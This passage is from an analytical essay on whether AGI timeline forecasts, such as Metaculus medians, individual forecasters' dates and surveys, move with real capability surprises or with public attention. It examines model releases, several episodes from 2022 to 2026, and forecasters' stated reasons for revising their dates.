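The labels "faster" and "slower" need caution too. If the median had been equally likely to move either way around each release, there would still have been a 29% chance of it moving earlier around 17 or more of the 30. The labels also don't account for non-arrival drift, which can move a forecaster's date six weeks later over a six-week window. A release that persuades her to move her date four weeks earlier would then be labeled "slower", because the date still ends up two weeks later.

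Another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, gives some support to this idea. Because the year is fixed, the probability does not drift upwards when nothing happens. The probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the "slower" ones, and fell around only one release in each group. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the "slower" releases were, on average, still good news, but less so than the "faster" ones.

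But the community has kept the probability above 95% since autumn 2023, leaving it little room to rise. The researchers therefore attribute the averages almost entirely to releases in 2022 and 2023, when their sample had only five "faster" releases and two "slower" ones.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in these samples are closed, so people can use them only through the company that makes them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases from November 2022 to August 2025, including 24 closed models and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It uses windows of 15 trading days on either side of each release.

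By the end of the window, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and risen by 0.13 points around open ones. The rise is less certain (p = 0.06). When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

By contrast, the Metaculus median forecast for the first general AI system shifted similarly around both types of release, even though the open models were further from the frontier on Arena scores. This might suggest that AGI forecasts follow attention more than capability, since a model close to the frontier should give forecasters more evidence about progress than one further behind.

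However, the attention explanation also predicts a difference between closed and open models. A flagship model from OpenAI or Google presumably gets far more coverage than Google's Gemma 1.1 or Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, although DeepSeek R1 was a famous exception. Björkegren does not measure coverage. If closed models were both more capable and more widely covered, both explanations predict that forecasts would move more around their releases.

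Overlapping windows could explain much of the similarity between open and closed releases. By Björkegren's dates, 17 of the 23 open releases came within 15 weekdays of a closed one, so each of those 17 shared at least half its forecast window with a closed release. Meta released Llama 3.3 the day after OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. Björkegren's regression for bond yields tries to separate the effects of nearby releases, but his forecast shifts are simple differences between the start and end of each window. The shifts for gpt-oss and GPT-5 are therefore nearly identical, whichever model caused them. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because bond-yield changes calculated the same way did differ between open and closed releases on the same dates. But bond prices respond quickly, while the Metaculus median can take weeks, which makes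 the effects of nearby releases harder to separate.

Noise could also easily hide a difference. Even if all 47 windows were independent, a comparison of 23 releases with 24 would have 80% power only if the gap between the groups was at least about 0.8 times the typical variation among releases. If forecast shifts typically varied by three months from one release to another, closed models would have to move the AGI date about two and a half months further than open ones for the study to detect the difference reliably. It could miss a smaller but still important difference. The similar shifts are therefore hardly any evidence that attention drives the forecasts.

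Björkegren's results also weaken the evidence for a link between forecasts and bonds. In his larger sample, the response of yields did not differ meaningfully depending on whether the AGI date moved earlier or later. Among closed models, an earlier AGI date was associated with a larger fall in yields, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but the estimate is extremely imprecise.

### A regression across releases

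These studies cannot separate forecasters' response to a model from their response to the headlines, because people read about a new model on the same day that they find out what it can do. A permutation test can show only that forecasts moved more than usual.

Releases do differ from one another, however, and those differences could help to separate the two explanations. The analyst would treat each release as one observation and fit the formula

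forecast shift = a + b × capability jump + c × attention jump + error

The capability jump is the model's score on a measure such as Epoch's index minus the score forecasters expected from the best model at that time. The attention jump is the rise in AI's share of news coverage during the window over the weeks before. The constant a includes the average drift. As in the monthly regression, a negative b would suggest that forecasters respond to evidence, and a negative c could come from hype or from informative coverage.

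Suppose two releases get equally heavy coverage, but one model beats expectations by three index points and the other only meets them. Attention is the better explanation if the forecast AGI date moves a month earlier around both releases, and capability is the better explanation if it moves only around the first. The most useful releases for separating the two explanations are therefore strong models that got little coverage and unremarkable models that got a lot.

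Nobody appears to have published this regression for AGI forecasts. Björkegren sorted releases by their distance from the frontier and found no consistent difference in bond yields. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices, comparing 29 releases from leading AI companies with 36 from other companies. It sorts releases by company, not by model quality. Neither study measures attention.

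Information about a model may leak to forecasters before its release. METR received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested o1 before the public could use it. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Björkegren notes that information about how much better GPT-5 would be had trickled out for months.

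People can also take months to act on what they learn from a model. In the discussion of GPT-4, one commenter mentioned a forecaster who had just conceded a bet against short timelines. The forecaster had changed his mind a few months earlier, partly because of ChatGPT.

If forecasters revise their dates before the window opens, the capability jump explains less of the change inside it, and b shrinks towards zero. Launch-day coverage still falls inside the window, so attention can look relatively more important than it is. Leaks might also help detect hype, though, because the weeks of rumours before a launch bring attention to a model that few people can test. If AGI dates tend to move earlier during those weeks and later again once the results come out, that would be a sign of hype. An analyst would need separate measures of attention before and after each launch to test for this pattern.

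The July 2026 study uses 30 release dates, but many of their windows cover the same weeks, and at most 13 of the dates can have windows that don't overlap. With 30 independent releases, the regression would have 80% power only if the partial correlation between attention and forecast shifts were above about 0.5. With 13, the threshold rises to about 0.73, so attention would have to explain more than half of the variation left after allowing for capability.

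Shorter windows would reduce the overlap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses windows that end between one and five trading days after a release. Windows this short work for share prices, but the Metaculus median moves too slowly for them. With individual forecasts, an analyst could use short windows and include only people who updated within them, though those people might react more strongly to news than other forecasters do.

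A model's release date is often unclear. Andrews and Farboodi dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 in the 2025 version of their paper and to 15 May in the 2026 version. They moved Google's Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025, the date for the Flash model, and replaced the December 2024 release of o1 with the September release of o1-preview. In each case, the old and new windows don't overlap, so changing the date would match the model to a different forecast shift.

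Fixing a rule for the event date in advance, such as the first day the public could use the model, would stop the analyst from picking whichever date gave the clearer result. Repeating the analysis with announcement dates would show how much the choice of rule matters.

An event study will be biased if it includes only releases that people remember as turning points, because people remember them partly for having changed expectations about AI. Including every release above a set size or benchmark score would avoid this. It would also add more models that hardly anyone wrote about, which the analyst needs in order to separate the effects of attention and capability in the regression.

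## Episodes in which attention and progress came apart

An analyst who can't separate attention from progress across all months can look for episodes in which only one of them moved. If coverage surged without any surprising progress, the forecast revision minus the drift gives an estimate of c, the coefficient on attention. If few people heard about an advance, the same subtraction gives an estimate of b, the coefficient on surprise. Both estimates are rough because a single episode can't average out the effects of other events in the same weeks.

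The five episodes here run from April 2022 to the summer of 2025, and none has a complete record. Nobody appears to have matched them with a series of article or search counts, and some Metaculus readings give only a year.

### April 2022

On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported that the Metaculus forecast for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036, and attributed the change to recent papers. He called it the AGI forecast, but the change was on the easier question, about weakly general AI. Alexander (2022) identified the question in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, and a commenter's description of its criteria as four tasks that AI had almost solved also fits it. Alexander wrote that the date had been in the 2040s for about a year before it dropped to 2033 in a week.

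A blogger who read Alexander's post kept checking the forecast and added the readings to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). The table combines them with earlier figures.

| Date of reading | Median on the easier question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Comment on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Comment on Leong |
| Early April 2022 | about 2042 | Leong |
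| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | Alexander |
| 19 April 2022, 2 p.m. | November 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 20 April 2022, 5:34 a.m. | 6 February 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
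| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |

Forecasters had real progress to react to. Alexander lists the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers could get better models from the same computing power. No index from the time measures how far these results beat expectations. Alexander wasn't sure they justified the change. They had cut the forecast time remaining until weak AGI by about half, yet he thought the past decade had contained four or five equally exciting advances.

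Alexander also considered a social explanation. Many people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum much concerned with the dangers of AI. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the forum's best-known writers, had announced there that he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. Alexander thought the post contained little new about dates but had frightened people, and he worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it. An earlier LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a related Metaculus forecast by a few percent.

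A commenter on Leong's post similarly guessed that hype about the papers and panic on LessWrong had drawn many people to the question, but couldn't tell whether those people had thought carefully or followed the crowd. Basil Halperin, an economist, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had joined. He noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

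Those 70 newcomers could account for the whole fall. Metaculus's formula would have given them about 87% of the weight if none of the other 284 had updated. Many of the others probably did update in such an eventful week, which would make the newcomers' share much smaller. Answering Halperin's question would require the individual forecasts.

The best sign that attention affected the forecast comes from the days after Alexander's post. Between 2 p.m. on 19 April and 5:34 the next morning, the median fell by nine months, and the blogger who recorded this mentions no new AI result. Alexander's readers may have looked at the falling forecast and pushed it down further. About 19 new predictions would have been enough to change the median substantially, so a few people may have caused the drop. The forecast was also noisy at quieter times, rising by 55 days over three days in June.

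By June the forecast date had moved another three years earlier. If the April fall had been a groundless panic, the date should have become later again. In May, DeepMind had released Gato, a single model that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, so the further fall may have been a response to new evidence. Slow updating or continuing excitement would have produced the same pattern.

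The forecast date had reversed before. It moved from 2050 to 2032 between early 2020 and August 2020, during which time OpenAI published GPT-3, but was back at 2047 by October 2021. Non-arrival drift explains little more than one of those 15 years, so by the reversal test, the response to GPT-3 was an overreaction. However, the date returned to 2032 in April 2022 and has been earlier than that since, so the 2020 forecast now looks better than the correction. Both shifts may have been mostly noise, since The Decoder reports that the question began with only about 20 forecasters.

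### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Sam Altman announced five days later that it had passed a million users. Specialists had less reason to be surprised, because OpenAI had built the chatbot from its GPT-3.5 models and developers had been paying to use closely related ones for months. If public attention drives AGI forecasts, those forecasts should have changed a lot after the release.

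Forecasts hardly moved at first after ChatGPT's release. On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* On 9 December, the blogger who had followed the April fall recorded a date of 30 October 2027, and concluded in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) that if ChatGPT had moved the forecast, it was "not by much". The post calls this date simply the prediction of AGI, but it continues the series that began with Alexander's post, so it belongs to the easier question.

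Because the October figure gives only a year, without a month, the shift could be 2 to 14 months. That would cut the time remaining by 5% to 21%, whereas in April the time remaining had halved in about two weeks. Some of the shift may also have happened before ChatGPT's release, since 30 of the 39 days between the readings came before it.

Nine days may have been too short for the full response, but the April fall shows that the median could move by years within a week when enough forecasters were paying attention. Far more people heard about ChatGPT than about PaLM or Chinchilla, yet the forecast moved much less after ChatGPT. This is evidence against an effect of general public attention, but weaker evidence about the attention of forecasters themselves, who may have been more excited in April.

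Both dates then moved by larger amounts. On 24 March 2023, Chris_Leong put the easier date a little over two years away and the harder one about ten. An undated article in The Decoder, written after GPT-4's release, gave January 2026 for the easier date and October 2031 for the harder one. The easier date was therefore about two years earlier than it had been on 9 December, and the harder date was seven to nine years earlier than at the end of October.

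Some of this may have been a delayed reaction to ChatGPT, but GPT-4 came out on 14 March and was clearly more capable. The easier question had 747 forecasters by then, more than twice as many as in April 2022. ChatGPT may have brought many of them to the site, so part of the movement may be due to a change in who was forecasting.

Hadshar provides another comparison, between a forecasting tournament with 169 participants that closed on 31 October and a survey the organisers ran from November to February, mostly after ChatGPT's release. Both asked for the chance that world economic output will exceed its previous peak by 15% in some year before 2100, which would probably require very powerful AI. The table gives the median answers. The tournament figures include only people who also took part in the survey.

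| Group | Tournament | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| Experts from all fields | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

No group became noticeably more bullish. The superforecasters' answer barely changed, and the fall among experts probably reflects the many extra people who answered the survey. Unlike the survey, the tournament also rewarded accuracy. The samples were small and the question was about economic growth, so these results add only a little to the evidence that ChatGPT did not change experienced forecasters' views.

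Forecasters disagreed widely. Seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a strong record, published the dates by which its members expected AI to be able to pass a demanding Turing test. Six members gave years between 2034 and 2039 for a 50% chance. A change in who answers could therefore easily move a group's forecast more than if everyone changed their date by a few months.

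### The o3 preview

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but the public couldn't use it until the following April. In the meantime, specialists could judge it by its benchmark scores. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, record that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. They did not accept the reported rise from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Under their rules, the best score that month rose only to 62%.

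AI Digest was running Binksmith and colleagues' survey when o3's results were announced. According to Binksmith and colleagues, o3's score on FrontierMath already exceeded the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later comparison implies that this median was about 28%, in which case o3 would have fallen slightly short. Either way, o3 had made most of the progress that respondents expected over a year. People who answered after the announcement generally gave higher forecasts.

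The survey also asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Binksmith and colleagues compare answers from before and after o3's announcement on 20 December for the benchmark questions, but not for this one. Doing so would give the most direct evidence available on how o3 affected AGI forecasts, though the people who answered before and after that date may have differed.

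The Metaculus record is less precise. A copy of Anthony's question page from no later than 21 December shows a median of 11 December 2026 for the easier date, based on 1,554 forecasters. Another copy, from no later than 30 December, shows a median of 14 October 2026, based on 1,581 forecasters. If the first copy was made before the announcement and the second after it, the median moved about two months earlier over that period, and the time remaining fell by roughly 9%.

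However, the copies could be older than those dates. The question gained about 0.4 forecasters a day in the first half of 2025, and at that rate 27 new forecasters would take more than two months to join. Either o3 brought a rush of newcomers or the copies were made much more than nine days apart. The 27 new forecasters could also have held up to 30% of the weight, enough to produce a two-month shift by themselves.

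The median forecast for the harder question moved further, but later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gives it as July 2031 at the start of 2025 and April 2030 by 22 February. That 15-month shift reduced the time remaining by about a fifth. The shift fits a slow response to o3 well, but DeepSeek R1 and bold claims from executives appeared in the same weeks. Altman said in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei said that something like a country of geniuses in a data centre was quite likely within two or three years.

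The movement did not last, and by January 2026 the forecast date for the harder question was November 2033, according to Wiblin, more than two years later than at the start of 2025. An older, undated copy of Anthony's page shows 31 July 2032 for the same question. If that copy is from autumn 2024, a forecast that moved one day later each day would have reached about autumn 2033 by January 2026. In that case, the excitement over reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would have had almost no lasting effect on the forecast.

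Wiblin gives reasons why forecasters could have changed their minds honestly, although a complete reversal is also what we would expect if they were following hype. People had hoped that training a model to reason about mathematics and code would make it better at everything. During 2025 it became clear that such models were still bad at tasks like booking a flight. He also cites estimates that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from longer thinking time, which is too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. Nobody could have known this in December 2024, so both changes in the forecasts may have been justified. Wiblin isn't very confident in this explanation.

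### DeepSeek R1

Attention to AI rose sharply after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, although R1 did not advance the frontier. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by 17% in a day as investors worried that good models might need fewer chips. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and OpenAI had already published higher scores for o3.

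Low cost was the main news, and specialists had known about it for a month. *AI #96*, a weekly newsletter, discussed DeepSeek's previous model, V3, on the day of its release in December, under the heading "The Six Million Dollar Model". Forecasters who followed the field closely therefore had little to learn from the headlines in late January, but they may have learned from R1 itself that a second company could build a reasoning model soon after OpenAI. That could reasonably move an AGI date earlier, since progress would depend less on any one company.

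If forecasts follow the press, the forecast dates should have moved earlier in the weeks after 27 January. On the harder question, they did move earlier between the start of January and 22 February, but there is no reading in between to show whether they moved before or after the shock. Even a daily series would be hard to interpret, because the five overlapping releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied began only three days after the shock.

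The headlines could also have moved forecasters in opposite directions, since some were about cheap AI and others about a bubble. The two reactions would then partly cancel out in the median.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and superhuman AI soon follows. Wiblin recalls "huge levels of popular coverage" and thinks it changed the mood among people interested in AI. His employer, 80,000 Hours, made a widely watched video about it. But few Americans named computers or technology as the country's main problem by the end of 2025. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had expected 2% to do so, about three times the actual share.

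The scenario came with no new AI system, but it contained arguments and forecasting models that could inform readers who hadn't seen them before. Wiblin notes that its writers expected AI to outperform the best programmers about a year and a half later than it does in the story. Some readers probably took the story's dates for a forecast anyway. Anyone who changed their AGI forecast to match the story would have been responding to the publicity.

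Forecasts moved the other way, toward later dates. On the harder question, the median went from April 2030 on 22 February to July 2032 on 9 August, a shift of 27 months in five and a half months. If the median drifts one day later for each day that passes, about 21 months of that shift remain unexplained. On the easier question, the date moved 200 days, from 14 October 2026 in the late-December copy to 2 May 2027 on 18 July. If that copy dates from 30 December, exactly 200 days had passed, so the net change matches drift alone over a period that included the R1 shock, the public release of o3 and months of talk about *AI 2027*.

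People who joined because of *AI 2027* presumably expected AGI sooner than most, so newcomers should also have favoured earlier dates. Either few of the 242 who joined between February and August came for that reason, or something else outweighed their influence.

Benchmark scores don't clearly show disappointing progress, which would be an obvious explanation for the change in the harder question's forecast. In early May, Binksmith and colleagues found that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 70% and that the best score on OSWorld was already about halfway to the median forecast for December. This looks like progress at or near the expected pace. The disappointment Wiblin describes was about skills those benchmarks don't measure. Neither attention nor benchmark progress explains the change in the forecast, though only attention predicts a change in the wrong direction.

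The long gap between readings makes this less conclusive, because the date may have moved earlier for a few weeks in April, when coverage was heavy, and then later by a larger amount. Comparing readings from late March and early May would be much more useful, and Metaculus's stored history should make that possible.

### Comparing the five episodes

The table gives a judgement on each episode. "Easier" and "harder" refer to the two Metaculus questions.

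| Episode | Attention | Progress | Forecast | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Surge on forums, forecasters up 25% | Several notable papers | Easier: about 2042 to January 2032 in about two weeks | Neither explanation, since both predict the fall |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Over a million users in days | Little that was new to specialists | Easier: 2028 to October 2027 | Evidence over public attention, weakly |
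| o3 preview, December 2024 | Mostly specialists, no count | FrontierMath from 2% to 24% | Easier: about two months earlier; harder: 15 months earlier by late February | Evidence, weakly, because the move overlaps with R1 and later reversed |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Press and stock-market shock | None at the frontier | No separate reading | Neither |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Wide coverage, no count | No new system | Harder: 27 months later by August; easier: about 200 days later by July | Against a large, lasting effect of hype, modestly |

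The three episodes in which attention rose without a matching advance are ChatGPT, R1 and *AI 2027*. The hype explanation predicts that the forecast date moved earlier in each. It moved slightly earlier in one and later by a larger amount in another, and its movement in the third is unknown. Even three earlier moves would have been weak support, because that would still happen one time in eight if attention had no effect and the date was equally likely to move either way each time.

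The episodes are also not a random sample. People remember April 2022 because the forecast moved so much. Alexander called the move the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. But in 27 months of pure noise, the largest move towards earlier dates would typically be about two standard deviations, which looks impressive when someone picks it out afterwards. If half of all months contain an exciting AI paper, a random jump has an even chance of coinciding with one, and the chance is higher if a heated forum debate also counts as a cause. The size of the April fall is therefore weaker evidence for either explanation than it would be if the date had been chosen in advance.

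Choosing episodes for their attention or progress is safer, but people are still more likely to remember the ones that changed forecasts, as they are with model releases. Leaving out the others makes both attention and evidence seem to affect forecasts more than they do.

Hindsight also affects how an analyst classifies each episode. R1 is classified as no advance because later models easily overtook it, but a forecaster in January 2025 might reasonably have thought cheap reasoning models would speed everything up. If she moved her AGI date earlier for that reason, the change would be listed in the table as a response to hype, even though she had acted on her best reading of the evidence.

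A fairer way to choose episodes would be to measure attention and capability surprise each month and divide each series by its usual variation. Before looking at any AGI forecasts, the analyst would list the ten months in which attention most exceeded surprise and the ten in which surprise most exceeded attention, then compare forecast revisions between the two groups. ChatGPT's first month would probably be on the first list, but April 2022 might not be on either.

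## Individual forecasters and the reasons they give

Following the same people over time removes the composition effect. If one person forecasts 2030 in January and 2028 in April, the change can't be due to newcomers joining the sample. Many forecasters also explain their revisions, so an analyst can compare their reasons with the evidence available at the time. But few people publish dated forecasts, and those who do choose when to publish.

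### Named forecasters since 2023

In April 2026, a LessWrong user posted a chart of well-known forecasters who had each given at least two dates for AGI, with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Todd did, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including the chart's creator.

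The Metaculus median on the harder question also moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Several individuals changed their forecasts in the same directions, so newcomers are unlikely to explain all of the movement on Metaculus. The chart is also evidence against the simplest hype explanation, in which ever-growing attention keeps moving forecast dates earlier. Excitement may have faded in 2025 and returned in 2026, but the chart includes no measure of attention to test this.

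The chart's creator warns that the forecasts are only loosely comparable. The chart was meant to cover forecasts of AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it also includes forecasts for a "superhuman coder" and for the automation of 99% of remote work. Some people used different definitions at different times, so their forecasts can appear to change when only the definition has changed.

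To keep the chart readable, its creator rounded the forecast dates to four points: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. A forecast from August 2025 appears under late 2025, so the chart can't show whether someone revised before or after GPT-5's release. The creator also had to guess many of the 80% intervals, so changes in their width mean little.

Counting only forecasters who revised their AGI dates leaves out those who looked at the same evidence and kept theirs. Forecasters without a new date are also less likely to publish.

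### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published unusually long records of their median forecasts for AGI's arrival. Kokotajlo's median was 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. GPT-3 came out in between, when the public paid far less attention to AI than it does now, so mass hype probably didn't cause the change. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lifland, who compiled the record, inferred the first from the 40% chance Kokotajlo gave to AGI by 2040, and the second is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself.

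His median moved to 2027 in December 2022, shortly after he joined OpenAI, and was still 2027 in January 2025, so the boom that followed ChatGPT had little visible effect on it. Over the next year he pushed it back by more than three years, to December 2030. If he had believed in a constant yearly chance of AGI, a year passing without AGI would have pushed it back by only one year.

Newspapers made the change look larger. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on a Guardian report, says the forecast for AI that can code autonomously moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. But 2027 was the team's single most likely year, not its median, and Kokotajlo's median for that milestone in January 2026 was late 2029. The article also quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, as saying that many people had moved their dates later as they realised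 how uneven AI's performance was. This matches Wiblin's explanation, but it is one expert's impression of other people's reasons.

In April 2026 both men moved their forecasts earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so good that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table sorts the main reasons by where they came from.

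| Change in the forecast | Source of the change |
|---|---|
| Added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Data on new systems |
| Switched to METR's January 2026 tasks | A new measurement, including of old systems |
| Cut the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | New systems, new tasks and further analysis of older results |
| Cut the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | A changed assumption, prompted by how impressive Opus 4.6 was |

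A rough calculation shows how much the changed assumption could matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12.3 doublings and reaching one year takes 10.7. With Kokotajlo's old figures, the wait is 12.3 × 5.5, or about 68 months. With his new ones it is 10.7 × 4, or about 43 months. The shorter requirement accounts for 6 to 9 of the 25 months saved, depending on which change the analyst makes first. (The team's own model also allows growth to speed up, so its dates are earlier.)

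Kokotajlo therefore counts Opus 4.6 twice, once as a point on METR's trend and once as a reason to lower his requirement from three years to one. This is justified if the model turned out to be more useful than its horizon suggested, but no formula connects "impressive" with a cut of that size. Lifland's date moved at least as much without the cut, although it started further away, so a large revision was possible without it.

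The team's dates moved only slightly earlier in August, although its method changed a lot. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

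The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A two-month doubling time would have given a date in spring 2027, about a year earlier. By comparison, the whole April revision was about a year and a half.

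Kokotajlo found it striking that estimates based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The team acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland saw results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his values for it.

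Public attention was also a direct input to the August forecast. The team estimates how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*, and one of its measures is the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem. That share had grown much less than the team predicted, which made events look slower and pushed the estimate later. In the comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a team member conceded that they perhaps should have left this measure out, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. The measure can have had little effect on Kokotajlo's final date, because he moved that date by only one month to reflect the whole comparison.

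A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra, then still unreleased, had influenced the forecast. The team member who replied didn't think it had, because the team already expects a more powerful model every few months. Someone who responds only to capability surprises shouldn't change their forecast because of a heavily publicised model that is about as good as expected.

METR's report on Anthropic in November did surprise the team. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess,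 AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Lifland and colleagues wrote that this put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and they moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They were responding to new information, but much of it was a guess about causes. The public version of METR's report leaves out the detailed evidence for its claim that growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, so most readers had to take that claim on trust.

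### When thinking changes a forecast

In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra attributed the change largely to thinking more and talking with people, rather than to events in the world.

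The reasons Cotra (2022) lists in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* mostly fit that description. The first is a lower bar for transformative AI. She had previously imagined AI doing almost everything remote workers can do, especially scientific research, but now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon automate the rest. She had also decided that the first such systems wouldn't need to learn new skills very efficiently.

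She lists events further down. Deep learning had continued to improve, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasts, though she was unsure how much this should count. She also corrected her 2020 estimate of computing power per dollar, which was too low by a factor of nearly ten.

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. This large change came mainly from further thought. Unlike an ideal reasoner, people haven't already worked out everything their evidence implies, so thinking more can improve a forecast without any news. In the regression, a revision like this belongs in the error term, and it makes the effects of both surprise and attention harder to detect.

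Forecasters can also pick up other people's excitement in conversation. Cotra wrote that most of her social group had accepted short timelines, and that she constantly heard criticism that her dates were too late but hardly any that they were too early. She also saw pressure in the opposite direction, since a big change would make her earlier work look less reasonable. One critic later argued that if events hadn't caused her revision, it was suspicious that her dates moved in the same direction as the mood around her. But her friends may have noticed the flaws in her original estimate before she did. Her revision came four months before ChatGPT, so any hype that influenced her came from a small circle rather than the general public.

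Forecasts can also change within a single discussion. Under a copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on LessWrong, a commenter placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then revised them to slightly later dates after thinking more carefully. The commenter said their views weren't very stable on reflection. An analyst who had recorded the two forecasts in successive months might have looked for news to explain the change.

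### Early dates and high benchmark forecasts

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. Epoch AI's author points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think AGI is decades away, because benchmarks leave out most of what makes workers useful. The author says this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

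This link suggests that many respondents consider benchmarks relevant to AGI, but it doesn't show what makes them change their minds. Suppose Ana expects a benchmark score of 80% by December and AGI in 2029, while Ben expects 40% and 2045. Their score forecasts differ by 40 points and their AGI forecasts by 16 years. If the actual score is 60%, it is lower than Ana expected and higher than Ben expected, so she should move her AGI date later and he should move his earlier if they trust the benchmark. If they don't trust it, neither will change their date.

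General optimism about technology, or a shared circle of friends, could produce the same link even if benchmark results never changed anyone's AGI date. Only surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their dates when results differ from their forecasts. In this survey, respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those with earlier dates, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39), so neither group seems to have had a clear advantage in judging progress.

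### Surveys that ask again

Repeating a survey helps only if the same people answer it. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and asked the same questions again in 2022. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of the 740 people in the second survey, about 6%, had also answered the first, so any change in the overall median could come from the other 94%.

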